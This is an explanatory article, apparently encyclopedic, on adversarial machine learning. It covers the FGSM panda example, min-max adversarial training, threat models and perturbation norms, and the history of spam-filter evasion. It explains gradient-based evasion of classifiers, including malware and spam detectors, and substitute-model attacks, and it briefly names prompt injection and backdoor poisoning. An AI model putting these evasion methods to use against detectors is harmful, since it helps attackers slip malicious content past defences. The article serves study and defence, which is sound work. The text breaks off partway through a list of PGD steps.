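# Adversarial machine learning: inputs made to cause malfunction, and hardening models as an optimisation problem

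## What adversarial machine learning is

Adversarial machine learning is the study of inputs deliberately designed to make a machine-learning system malfunction, and of ways to build systems that withstand them. The field began with spam filters in the early 2000s and now includes image recognition, malware detection and chatbots. Its best-known example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, correctly labelled a photograph of a panda with 57.7% confidence. After the researchers added a faint pattern, computed to mislead the network but too slight for a person to notice, it labelled the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

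The pattern on its own looks like coloured static. GoogLeNet labelled it "nematode", a kind of worm, with 8.2% confidence, so it classified neither the original picture nor the pattern alone as a gibbon. The pattern changed each value in the picture by .007, roughly the smallest step in brightness that an 8-bit picture file records. According to *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), a standard 8-bit PNG file cannot store the change, so nobody could have uploaded the altered panda as an ordinary picture. Other attacks have had more practical effects. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) mention altered images that made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes and caused stop signs to be misclassified as speed limit signs.

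### Models, training and the gradient

A model, in this field, is a mathematical function: numbers go in and numbers come out. GoogLeNet takes in the brightness of every pixel and puts out a percentage for each of a thousand possible labels. A model that picks from a fixed list of labels like this is a classifier, and the percentage beside the chosen label is its confidence. (Confidence is just another output. As the panda shows, it need have little to do with being right.)

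The function's behaviour depends on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers. For example, a simple spam filter could have one parameter per word, such as +2 for "free" and −3 for "seminar", and block any message whose total is above zero. A neural network such as GoogLeNet also multiplies and adds, but it has millions of parameters arranged in layers, and the results of one layer become the inputs of the next.

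Training finds the model's parameters from examples with known labels. For each example, a formula called the loss measures how wrong the model's output is. The loss is near zero if the model gave the right label high confidence, and large if it gave that label little. The gradient of the loss is a list of numbers, one per parameter, each giving how fast the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. The training program moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with the next examples, many thousands of times. Engineers then measure the model's accuracy on a test set of examples not used in training.

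An attacker can use the same calculus to change the input instead of the parameters. The attacker holds the parameters fixed, takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the *input*, which gives one number per pixel, and moves each pixel in the direction that raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues made the panda's pattern this way, raising or lowering every value by .007 depending only on the sign of its gradient. The calculation takes little effort because the software that trains a network already has the machinery for it. The invented spam filter can be fooled without calculus. A message containing "free" scores +2, but when the spammer adds "seminar", the total drops to −1 and the message goes through.

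### Two framings

In the attack framing, an adversarial example is an input that someone has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* quotes this definition from Goodfellow and others. It is looser than the one in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, which required a small, worst-case change to an example from the dataset. The looser definition is more useful because it also covers inputs that have visibly changed, such as a spam email with fifty innocent words added.

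This framing draws attention to the attacker's intent and to the fact that an attacker may need only one input that works. It leaves out how well the model handles ordinary inputs. A spam filter that blocks every message lets no disguised spam through, but it also blocks all legitimate mail. The framing also sets no limit on how much the attacker can change an input. Without a limit, it becomes unclear whether the model has made a mistake, because a picture of a panda can be altered so much that it becomes a picture of a gibbon.

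In the optimisation framing, the defender wants model parameters that do the task well while anticipating attacks and minimising the harm from them. Goodfellow and colleagues describe training on attacked inputs as "minimizing the worst case error when the data is perturbed by an adversary". This places a maximisation inside a minimisation, because the defender searches for damaging inputs, as an attacker would, and chooses parameters that reduce the error on them. In *Wild Patterns*, a review of the field's first decade, Biggio and Roli (2017) correspondingly recommend simulating attacks before real attackers arrive.

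Treating hardening as an optimisation problem makes the trade-off explicit. Blocking more disguised spam may mean blocking more real mail, and the defender has to decide how much of one to accept for how much of the other. But the calculation prepares the model only for the attacks the defender has listed. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues made this criticism of the game-theoretic work of their day, arguing that real constraints on attackers were too complex and multi-faceted for it. Their example was malicious PDF files. An attacker cannot feasibly remove content from such a file, and adding content may change several of the measured features together, so a simple cap on the number of changes describes the attacker badly.

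### How official bodies define the field

Vassilev and colleagues define adversarial machine learning as the study of attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine-learning systems. They also include the design of systems that can withstand these attacks, a property they call robustness. They organise their report around the attacks, which they sort by the type of system, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For generative systems, which produce text or images, the attacks include prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a language model reads. They decline to recommend how much risk an organisation should accept, because this depends on how the system is used. That is reasonable for a taxonomy, but anyone trying to balance reducing harm against other goals will have to set that level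 themselves.

NIST published a draft successor on 9 November 2026 and is taking comments until 18 December. The abstract of the draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), describes the taxonomy in almost the same words as before, but replaces "AI systems" with "SI systems". The draft's keywords still begin with "artificial intelligence", so the subject appears to be the same.

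NIST's guidance is voluntary, but Article 15 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act is binding on providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. These systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The attacks that providers must address, where appropriate, include poisoning of training data, inputs designed to make a model err, and attacks on confidentiality. The Act is closer than NIST's taxonomy to treating hardening as an optimisation problem, because it requires both accuracy and resistance to attack. But it asks only for an "appropriate" level of each, so, like the taxonomy, it doesn't specify how much of one to trade for the other.

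The two bodies also use "robustness" differently. In Article 15, it mainly means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and deliberate attacks come under cybersecurity. NIST, like most researchers in the field, uses it to mean withstanding deliberate attacks. A provider that calls its model "robust" may therefore have tested it against faults, attacks or both.

### Where the subject stops

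Every classifier makes mistakes even when nobody is attacking it, and Vassilev and colleagues put these outside the field. Chance shifts in the data, such as those caused by a new camera, fog or a year's worth of new slang, also fall outside it. Engineers call gradual shifts concept drift and deal with them by retraining. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) explain why that does not cover the adversarial case. Methods for drift let the data change over time, but they do not allow for changes that depend on the classifier, such as spammers changing their emails because of what the filter blocks.

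Small changes designed to fool a model can cause far more errors than stronger random noise. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, measured this difference on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. For one small network, changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, designed to fool that network, made it misclassify every digit. Random noise of 0.1, nearly twice as strong, caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused 5%. In another test, they added so much noise that a person could hardly read the digits, and accuracy was still 51%. Testing these networks only with random noise would have made them seem very robust.

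*When Not to Classify* (2017) separates three types of attack on classifiers: poisoning, reverse engineering and test-time evasion. In poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data, either to make the model generally worse or to plant a backdoor, a hidden response set off by a chosen trigger. In reverse engineering, or model extraction, the attacker sends a private model many queries until the answers reveal its decision rule. Privacy attacks, a separate type, target the training data, for instance to find out whether it included a certain person's record. Extraction and privacy attacks seek information, and the model may work perfectly throughout. In evasion, as in the panda example, the attacker changes the input to a finished model.

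Attackers can combine these attacks by stealing information about a model and using it to cause a malfunction. Biggio and colleagues considered an attacker who does not know the target model's parameters but can see the labels it assigns. This attacker collects similar data, uses the target to label it, trains a substitute model on the results, and then computes the evasion attack on the substitute.

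### Origins, 2004 to 2014

Early statistical spam filters learned from a user's own mail how often each word occurred in spam and in legitimate messages. In December 2002 the programmer Paul Graham, who had popularised the method, argued that spammers could not beat it by adding innocent words. He reasoned that the words that would help them most, the names of a recipient's friends and terms from the recipient's work, differ for each person and that a spammer has no way to learn them.

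John Graham-Cumming tested two attacks on a filter called POPFile and presented them at a spam conference at MIT in 2004. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, gives the results. Adding random words was nearly useless: 0.04% of the altered messages got through. In the other attack, a remote image hidden in each message reported back if the message had arrived, and a second filter learned from the words in those that had. After 10,000 messages to a single user, Graham-Cumming had a small set of words that could carry spam past that user's filter. So Graham was right about guessing and wrong about learning. Graham-Cumming still called the attack impractical, since a mail program that does not load remote images cuts off the feedback. (Spam researchers of the time called all such tricks "poisoning". Adding words to get one message delivered is evasion in today's vocabulary.)

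Dalvi and colleagues' paper from that year already treats the same contest fully as an optimisation problem. It seeks a classifier that is "optimal given the adversary's optimal strategy". They started with naive Bayes, a simple filter that adds up the evidence from each word, much like the invented one above. Their spammer gains 20 units for every spam that gets through and, in the simplest version, loses 1 unit for every word added. For each message, the spammer finds the additions that would bring it under the filter's threshold with the smallest loss, and makes them only if that loss is less than the gain.

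Then the classifier gets its reply. Legitimate senders do not disguise their mail, so only one quantity needs revising, the probability of seeing a given message *m* if it is spam:

P_new(*m* | spam) = the sum of P(*x* | spam) over every original message *x* that the spammer would send as *m*.

Those originals include *m* itself if the spammer would leave it unchanged. A message can now arouse suspicion even if each of its words looks innocent, because disguised spam would look the same.

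The researchers tried this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. These are the numbers of spam messages missed, at the lightest of the three penalties they set for blocking legitimate mail:

| Filter | No attack | Added words | Synonyms swapped in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary naive Bayes | 94 | 481 | 408 |
| Filter that anticipates the spammer | – | 93 | 164 |

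The attack that added words completely defeated the ordinary filter, but the anticipating filter undid all the damage without blocking any legitimate messages. With the synonym attack, some damage remained. Both results somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the spammer behaved exactly as the filter assumed and both sides knew the costs. Dalvi and colleagues concede that such knowledge is unlikely in practice.

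They also ran the contest for many rounds, and the filter's score swung between two values without ever settling. The innocent words that the spammer favoured in one round appeared in so much spam that the retrained filter counted them as signs of spam. The spammer then dropped them, the filter began to count them as innocent again, and a round later the spammer went back to using them.

In 2006, Marco Barreno and colleagues published a broad taxonomy of attacks on learning systems in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, a forerunner of the kind NIST now publishes. Most evasion work up to then concerned linear classifiers, which add up weighted features, and some researchers hoped that more complicated models would be harder to evade. Biggio and colleagues ended much of that hope in 2013. Their attack changed a malicious sample by following the gradient of the classifier's score until the sample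 passed as legitimate. It applied to any classifier whose score has a gradient, including neural networks, and it easily evaded the malicious PDF detectors they tested.

Szegedy and colleagues gave adversarial examples their name in a paper released at the end of 2013. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it a label they had chosen, which in one set of pictures was always "ostrich". People were surprised less that this worked than that such small changes were enough, because researchers had assumed that a network which recognised an image would also recognise almost identical ones. Many of the altered images also fooled networks that had a different design or had been trained on different pictures, so the fault was not specific to one training run.

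When Goodfellow and colleagues published the panda example a year later, they described the defence as a game against an adversary, as Dalvi's group had done ten years before, but their adversary was much simpler. Dalvi's spammer had a budget and a product to sell, and would stop altering an email once the changes kept it from selling anything. The only constraint on the attacker in the panda paper is a limit, ε, on how much each pixel may change. This limit is easy to put into an equation, but it is much harder to tell whether any real attacker is bound by it.

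## Stating the problem: the task, the allowed attacks and the worst-case loss

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the loss small on average. Let θ (theta) stand for all of a model's parameters, x for an input, y for its correct label and L(θ, x, y) for the loss. Training then seeks the θ that gives the lowest value of

E[ L(θ, x, y) ]

where E, the expected value, is the average over all the inputs and labels that the model could meet. Nobody has that whole collection, so engineers average over the training examples instead.

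Rare failures have little effect on the average loss. If one picture in a million fools the model, fixing that fault would barely lower the average, but an attacker who finds the picture can send it every time.

### The min-max formula

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built the attacker into the goal. They let an adversary change each input before it reaches the model, and look for the θ that minimises the average of the resulting losses:

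min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

δ (delta) is a change to the input, a list of numbers to add to x, one for each pixel value. The perturbation set S contains every change the attacker is allowed to make. For a given model and input, the inner maximum is the loss after the most damaging change in S. E averages these worst losses over the data, and minimising finds the θ for which the average is lowest. The label y stays the same because adding a faint pattern to a picture of a panda doesn't change what the picture shows.

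The attacker solves the inner problem, finding the worst δ, and the defender solves the outer problem, choosing θ. Mądry and colleagues point out that most earlier work fits this scheme. The known attacks approximately solved the inner problem (the panda's pattern came from a single step towards the maximum), and training on attacked inputs approximately solved the outer one. If S contains only δ = 0, the formula reduces to ordinary training.

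Because the maximum is inside the minimum, the attacker moves second, knows θ and can respond to whatever model the defender has built. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, explain why this order matters. An attacker who had to move first would need a method that does not depend on the model, and such a method produces a fixed kind of input. The defender could then collect samples and train a model to handle them.

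The idea of minimising a maximum comes from the statistician Abraham Wald, who developed it from 1939 onwards. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950) considers how to choose a decision rule without knowing which probability distribution the data come from. For example, an inspector may have to accept or reject a batch of goods after checking a sample, without knowing what proportion of the batch is defective. Every rule has a risk, roughly its expected loss, which depends on that unknown proportion. The minimax solution is the rule whose highest risk, over all possible proportions, is lowest. Wald thought this solution reasonable when nobody knows how likely each possibility is.

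Wald described the problem as a game against Nature, but admitted that "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" the risk. A real attacker does wish to, so the pessimism is easier to justify here than it was in Wald's own examples. The maximum also sits in a different place. Wald's Nature chooses one distribution for all the data, whereas Mądry's attacker chooses a new change for every input, which is why the maximum is inside the average. (Mądry and colleagues were not the first to apply the idea to neural networks. They credit Huang and colleagues and Shaham and colleagues, who had each studied a version in 2015.)

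### What a small value guarantees

If the worst-case loss on an input is small enough, no perturbation in the allowed set S can make the model mislabel that input. This holds whatever method an attacker uses to find the perturbation, including methods not yet invented. Training against a list of known attacks does not guarantee this.

The average worst-case loss limits the share of inputs on which attacks can succeed. The usual loss for a classifier is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right label. When the model prefers a wrong label, the right one has a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.693. If the average worst-case loss is 0.05, attacks can succeed on at most 0.05 / 0.693, or about 7%, of inputs, because a larger share would push the average above 0.05 even if the loss on every other input were zero.

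So the guarantee holds on average and gives no assurance about any particular input. Gilmer and colleagues describe the usual measure of robustness as "an expectation over the data distribution, not a worst case guarantee". The operator of a photo-sorting service may be content with a 7% failure rate, but a person whose face is among that 7% gets no protection, and an attacker who can choose the starting input will pick one of those.

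The calculation also needs the true maximum loss, and finding one damaging change shows only that the worst case is at least that bad. According to *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), finding the exact worst case is intractable in general, and for the usual limits on the size of the change it is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known method can solve every case quickly.

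### A linear example

With a linear classifier, the whole problem can be solved by hand. Take a model with three inputs and a weight for each, w = (2, −1, 0.5). Its score is the sum of each input times its weight, and it assigns the label +1 if the score is above zero and −1 if it is below. For the input x = (0.6, 0.4, 0.2), whose correct label is +1, the score is

2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9

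so the model is right.

Now suppose an attacker can change every coordinate by up to 0.3. Each coordinate adds to the score separately, so the attacker can choose each change separately. The first coordinate has a positive weight, so the attacker lowers it by 0.3, which takes 0.6 off the score. The second has a negative weight, so the attacker raises it by 0.3, which takes off another 0.3. Lowering the third by 0.3 takes off 0.15. The total reduction is 1.05, or 0.3 × 3.5, where 3.5 is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The altered input is (0.3, 0.7, −0.1), its score is −0.15, and the label flips.

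Of the eight ways to move all three coordinates up or down by exactly 0.3, only this one changes the label from +1.

(If the inputs were brightness values, the third could not go below zero. The attacker would have to stop there, and the score would be −0.10, which still flips the label. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) lists keeping inputs valid among the practical limits that a perturbation set should reflect.)

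Compare a second model, w′ = (1, 0, 0), which uses only the first coordinate. Its score for x is 0.6. The attacker can take off at most 0.3, so the score stays positive and the label stays correct. To compare the two models by their loss, use the logistic loss, which is the usual loss for two labels:

loss = ln(1 + e^(−y × score))

| Model | Score, no attack | Loss, no attack | Score, worst attack | Loss, worst attack |
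|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | 0.9 | 0.341 | −0.15 | 0.771 |
| w′ | 0.6 | 0.437 | 0.3 | 0.554 |

If these are the only two candidates, ordinary training selects w and the min-max formula selects w′. The second model doesn't use two of the coordinates, which makes its predictions less confident but also prevents an attacker from affecting its output by changing those coordinates.

The choice between w and w′ depends on the size of the limit, and w still has the lower worst-case loss when the limit is below 0.12 per coordinate. The choice also depends partly on the scale of the weights, since doubling w′ would give it the lower loss even without an attack. The limit at which the label flips does not depend on scale, because doubling every weight doubles both the score and the amount the attacker can subtract from it. That limit is 0.9 / 3.5, or about 0.26, for w, and 0.6 for w′.

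Whether w′ is the better model also depends on how often attacks happen. The min-max formula treats every input as attacked. When only some are, w′ has the lower average loss if attacks make up more than about 31% of inputs. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison of real image classifiers by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow. In that comparison, a defender had to expect an attacker at least 7.1% of the time to prefer one of the hardened models to an ordinary one. In a separately signed passage of Gilmer and colleagues' paper, Goodfellow argues that it is usually too pessimistic to assume an attacker is always present and too optimistic to assume one never is.

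### The general rule for linear models

The same reasoning works for any linear model. If the attacker may move every coordinate by up to ε, the most that can come off the score through coordinate *i* is ε times the absolute value of its weight, |wᵢ|. The attacker can reach that maximum in every coordinate at once, so the worst change lowers the score for the correct label by exactly

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

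Mathematicians write the sum in brackets as ‖w‖₁. Since the logistic loss rises as that score falls, the worst change for the score is also the worst for the loss. The inner problem then has an exact answer, and the min-max formula becomes an ordinary minimisation, over w, of the average of

ln(1 + e^(−y(w·x) + ε‖w‖₁))

where w·x is the score. Researchers still use this form: *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) takes it as the starting point for a study of how such training behaves. It goes back to Goodfellow and colleagues, though their printed version has a slip. It multiplies the ε term by the label too, so on examples labelled −1 it would reward large weights instead of penalising them.

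The rule explains how changes too small to see can have a large effect. If the weights have an average absolute value of *m*, the score can fall by ε × *m* × *n*, which grows with the number of inputs, *n*. With ε = 0.01 and *m* = 0.1, an attacker can shift the score of a three-input model by only 0.003. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs, so the same ε and *m* give a shift of about 150. Random noise shifts the score far less, because its positive and negative effects mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the unaltered digits, and 99% of the digits after the worst change with ε = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

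The ε‖w‖₁ term resembles L1 regularisation, which adds a penalty for large weights to the loss, but here the term is inside the loss. Once the model's score is high enough to leave a comfortable margin even under the worst attack, the loss is close to zero and the term hardly matters. An ordinary L1 penalty would keep pushing the weights down regardless of the margin.

### The attacker's goal and knowledge

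The perturbation set is only one part of a threat model. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide a threat model into the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without a threat model, a claim that a defence works is either impossible to refute or trivially false. For example, an attacker with no limits could alter the network's weights, and no training method would protect against that.

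An attacker may want to cause any error or one particular error. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines an untargeted attack as successful when the model's label for the altered input differs from y, and a targeted attack as successful when that label equals y*, a label the attacker has chosen. In the inner problem, a targeted attacker therefore looks for the δ that makes the loss for y* as small as possible, instead of the δ that makes the loss for y as large as possible. Every successful targeted attack also produces an error, so a guarantee against any error covers both goals.

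Sometimes only one kind of error matters. In malware detection, an example from Carlini and colleagues, the defender may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless. The min-max formula can handle this if S varies between examples, as it does in *Robustifying Binary Classification to Adversarial Perturbation* (Salehi and Hassibi, 2020). For a harmless program, S would then contain only the change of zero. Dalvi's spam filter relied on a similar assumption, that only spammers disguise their mail.

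A white-box attacker knows the model and its defences completely, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Some researchers add a grey-box level in between, and a no-box level for attackers who cannot send queries. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming the attacker has full knowledge, following Kerckhoffs' principle, an 1883 rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. The defender may still keep a small secret, like an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and attackers cannot work it out from the system's outputs. A fixed random vector added to every output would not qualify, because an attacker could recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

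The min-max formula assumes that the attacker has full knowledge of the model, because the attacker maximises the loss of the actual θ. An attacker who knows less cannot find anything worse than that maximum, so the guarantee also covers black-box attacks. A guarantee against black-box attacks alone would not cover an attacker with full knowledge. Some attackers may know less, though. Gilmer and colleagues note that a social media site might ban someone after the first forbidden upload, which would leave little chance to study the filter. A defender who prepares for the stronger attacker could then be giving up accuracy unnecessarily.

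The formula also puts no limit on the attacker's computing power. Cryptographers usually set one, and Mądry and colleagues suggest an equivalent for machine learning, which is to consider only attackers who use just the gradient of the loss. This weakens the guarantee, but defenders have some hope of solving the resulting problem.

### Limits on size, and rules about content

Most work on images limits the size of the change with a norm, a formula that turns a list of numbers into a single size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value, so an ℓ∞ limit of ε lets the attacker change every value by up to ε. The linear example and the panda picture both used this limit. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole change, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. A third measure, ℓ0, counts how many values have changed, regardless of how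 much. Carlini and colleagues suggest it for features that can only be on or off, such as whether a word appears in an email.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of hardened image classifiers, uses an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 or an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Each photograph consists of 3,072 brightness values between 0 and 1. An attacker who changes every value by 8/255 makes a change with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. Under the ℓ2 limit, an attacker can change a single value by 0.5, about 16 times the ℓ∞ limit. Each limit therefore allows changes that the other excludes, so a classifier that withstands every change allowed under one limit may still fail under the other.

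The two linear models show the same thing:

| Allowed change to x | Worst score of w | Worst score of w′ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Every coordinate by up to 0.3 (ℓ∞) | −0.15 | 0.30 |
| Total length of up to 0.3 (ℓ2) | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| One coordinate, to any value from 0 to 1 (ℓ0) | −0.30 | 0.00 |

Under the ℓ2 limit, w keeps the correct label, but under the ℓ0 limit it fails. Even w′ scores zero under the ℓ0 limit, favouring neither label, because it uses only one coordinate.

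For the ℓ2 row, Salehi and Hassibi derive that the score falls by ε times the ℓ2 length of the weights, here 0.3 × 2.29. The attacker does this by moving x directly against w. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024) extends the rule to any norm by replacing the ℓ2 length with the "dual" norm of the weights, which is the largest change in score that a perturbation of size one can cause. For ℓ∞ perturbations, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, and for ℓ2 perturbations it is the ℓ2 length again.

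The choice of norm can even decide whether the new objective picks a different model. Salehi and Hassibi study data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly, with an adversary who alters the training examples. They prove that when every example has the same small enough ℓ2 limit, the robust classifier points in the same direction as the ordinary max-margin classifier, which keeps its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Ordinary training with the logistic loss also tends towards that classifier, so in this case allowing for the adversary does not change the labels the classifier assigns. When the limits differ, the robust classifier stays further from the examples that the adversary can move most. In a simulation where the adversary could alter 40% of the examples, the robust classifier made fewer errors than the max-margin classifier once the changes were large.

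Norms suit images because small changes to brightness rarely change what a picture shows. For many other inputs, the natural limit is on what the input must still do. An altered piece of malware must still run and do its damage, but it may be twice as long as the original and share hardly any code with it. S then becomes the set of all programs that deliver the same payload. This set describes the attacker realistically, but it is hard to optimise over because nobody can list its members and no gradient leads from one working program to the next.

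Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they must preserve:

| Restriction on the attacker | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody may be able to notice the change | They found no convincing case |
| The content of a given input must survive | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| The input must look ordinary | Walking past guards and face-recognition cameras in a disguise |
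| The input must carry some payload | Spam and malware |
| None | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

In the first two rows, the attacker has to work from a given input. In the other three, the attacker chooses or builds the input, so it makes little sense to define S as a set of changes around some x. Someone typing to a chatbot usually has the same freedom. Visible changes also don't always matter. Viewers of the boxing match want the illegal stream to work and will put up with a cropped picture or a strange border.

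### Do real attackers make small changes?

Gilmer and colleagues looked at more than fifty papers on defences and found nearly the same rules in all of them. The attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it by up to ε in some norm. Many of the papers presented this as a security problem, but Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real system whose attackers had to obey these rules.

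The most common example in the papers was a stop sign with tiny alterations that a self-driving car would misread. Gilmer and colleagues reply that an attacker could cover the sign with a bag or knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a safe car has to cope with missing ones anyway. They raise similar objections to the other common examples. A driver who subtly alters a licence plate to fool a speed camera's software may still have to deal with the human who reviews the photograph, so a spray that spoils the photograph would be more useful. Someone who alters a cheque so that a machine reads a larger amount might likewise be caught when a bank teller looks at it.

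Attackers can also fool a camera by visibly changing a sign. Researchers at the security company McAfee stuck a two-inch strip of black tape on a speed limit sign, which fooled a Tesla's camera system and made the car drive 50 miles an hour over the limit. The tape covers a small part of the sign, so it might count as a small change under an ℓ0 limit. But black tape on a white sign changes the pixels it covers by far more than 8/255.

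Norms are also a poor guide to what people notice. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but for most pictures it is a large change in any of these norms. Of two altered pictures at the same ℓ2 distance from the original, one can look almost unchanged and the other obviously damaged. Raising ε enough to allow the subtle changes therefore also allows obvious ones.

Some attackers don't need to alter their inputs. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. Many of the defences they reviewed made more mistakes on unaltered inputs than an undefended model, which made them easier to beat this way.

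Carlini, Goodfellow and colleagues accept that the norm-based threat model is highly limited and does not match real threats perfectly. They defend it as a first test because a model that cannot resist small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks, although one that passes may still fail against them. Croce and colleagues likewise call this kind of robustness "necessary but not sufficient".

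The formula makes safety against small changes necessary for safety against realistic attacks only when the realistic set contains the small changes. The maximum loss over a set is at least as high as the maximum over any part of it, so a model that is safe against the whole set is also safe against the part. This applies to an attacker who uploads image files and can change any pixel by any amount. It does not strictly apply to someone who puts tape on a road sign, because they cannot adjust every pixel in the car's camera by 8/255. A car could in principle be safe against everything people can do to a sign and still fail the small-change test. Carlini and colleagues' "almost certainly" is therefore a judgement about how models tend to behave, not a mathematical result.

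Norms also make altered inputs easier to label. A defender testing a model on such inputs needs their correct labels, and if the changes are small enough, each altered picture can keep its original's label without anyone looking at it. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge this advantage, and say that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had intended the small-change problem as a toy problem whose solution might carry over to others. In the view of Gilmer and colleagues, this had not happened by 2018. The best defences optimised the chosen measure directly and seemed not to help under other threat models. Croce and colleagues are more positive, citing studies in which training against small changes also improved robustness to changes not covered in training, and others in which it helped models learn new tasks or made them easier to interpret.

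Both sides agree that passing the small-change test does not make a system secure. For defending a particular system, Gilmer and colleagues' advice is more useful: start from what its attackers actually do and choose S to match. Researchers comparing training methods may be better served by a simple S that others can reproduce than by a realistic one that can't be written down.

### When the perturbation set is wrong

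S can be too small. The model w′ is guaranteed to keep the right label for x if no coordinate moves by more than 0.3, and it actually keeps that label up to 0.6. If the real attacker can move coordinates by 0.7, the score falls to −0.1 and the label flips. The guarantee for changes up to 0.3 is still true, but it doesn't cover this attack.

S can also have the wrong shape, and then a defence that withstands attacks within S may give no protection against attacks outside it. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, and it kept more than 89% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried. Gilmer and colleagues attacked this defence under a different rule, which let them change the background by any amount as long as the digit stayed recognisable. They counted every pixel more than two steps away from a bright one as background. Accuracy fell to 0%,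 though a person could still read the digits. They also tried drawing a line across the digit at a random angle, which needs no knowledge of the network. Half the time, this caused an error within six attempts.

Croce and colleagues note that researchers typically choose S so that every altered input keeps its true label. If S is too large and allows changes that turn a panda into a real gibbon, the formula penalises a model for correctly calling it a gibbon. In the linear example, a limit above 0.6 per coordinate lets the attacker push the score for x below zero unless all the weights are zero. The solution to the min-max formula for this example is then the all-zero model, which ignores its input.

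A limit that is too large can also expose a faulty test. Mądry and colleagues point out that Shaham, Yamada and Negahban had reported 70% accuracy with changes of up to 0.7 per pixel. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an attacker who can change every pixel by just over 0.5 can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can then do better than guess. The true worst-case accuracy must have been far below 70%, and the attack used in the test had failed to find the worst change.

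## Finding the worst input

For a linear model, the attacker can find the worst change with a one-line formula. No such formula exists for a neural network, so the attacker has to search S for the change that gives the highest loss. Most searches follow the gradient, which describes the loss only near the current point.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues called the method behind the panda picture the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. The altered input is

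x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

where ∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and "sign" replaces each number in it with +1 or −1. The method needs only one gradient calculation.

FGSM finds the exact worst input in S for a linear model with the logistic loss. The score changes at the same rate everywhere, so the gradient of the loss has the same signs at every point in S, and a direction that raises the loss at the start keeps raising it up to the edge. For the model w = (2, −1, 0.5) and a correct label of +1, the signs are −, + and −, which matches the worst change found earlier.

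FGSM treats a neural network's loss as if it were linear throughout S. In one early test with ε = 0.25, this approximation was good enough to make a network trained on MNIST misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits. Goodfellow and colleagues took such results as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradicts the strict form of this explanation. The networks it examines are linear within small regions of the input space and bend at the borders between them. An image and its FGSM version lay in different regions, and the network's output bent more often along the line towards the FGSM version than along lines in random directions. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, found that a network's raw score for the attacker's chosen label rose in nearly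 a straight line between an image and its altered version. The two findings are compatible, since an output with many small bends can still change in a fairly straight line overall, but an attacker can't count on that.

### Why one step can mislead

Suppose the attacker controls one number δ between −1 and 1, and the loss, measured from its starting value, is δ − 1.5δ². At δ = 0 the slope is 1, so FGSM moves the full distance to δ = 1. The loss there is −0.5, below the starting loss of 0. FGSM has stepped past the peak and made the input easier for the model.

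Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. (The attacker is climbing, but the name comes from descending on the negative of the loss.) It works like this:

1. Choose a random starting point in S.
2. Calculate the gradient there and move every pixel by a step size α in the direction of its sign.
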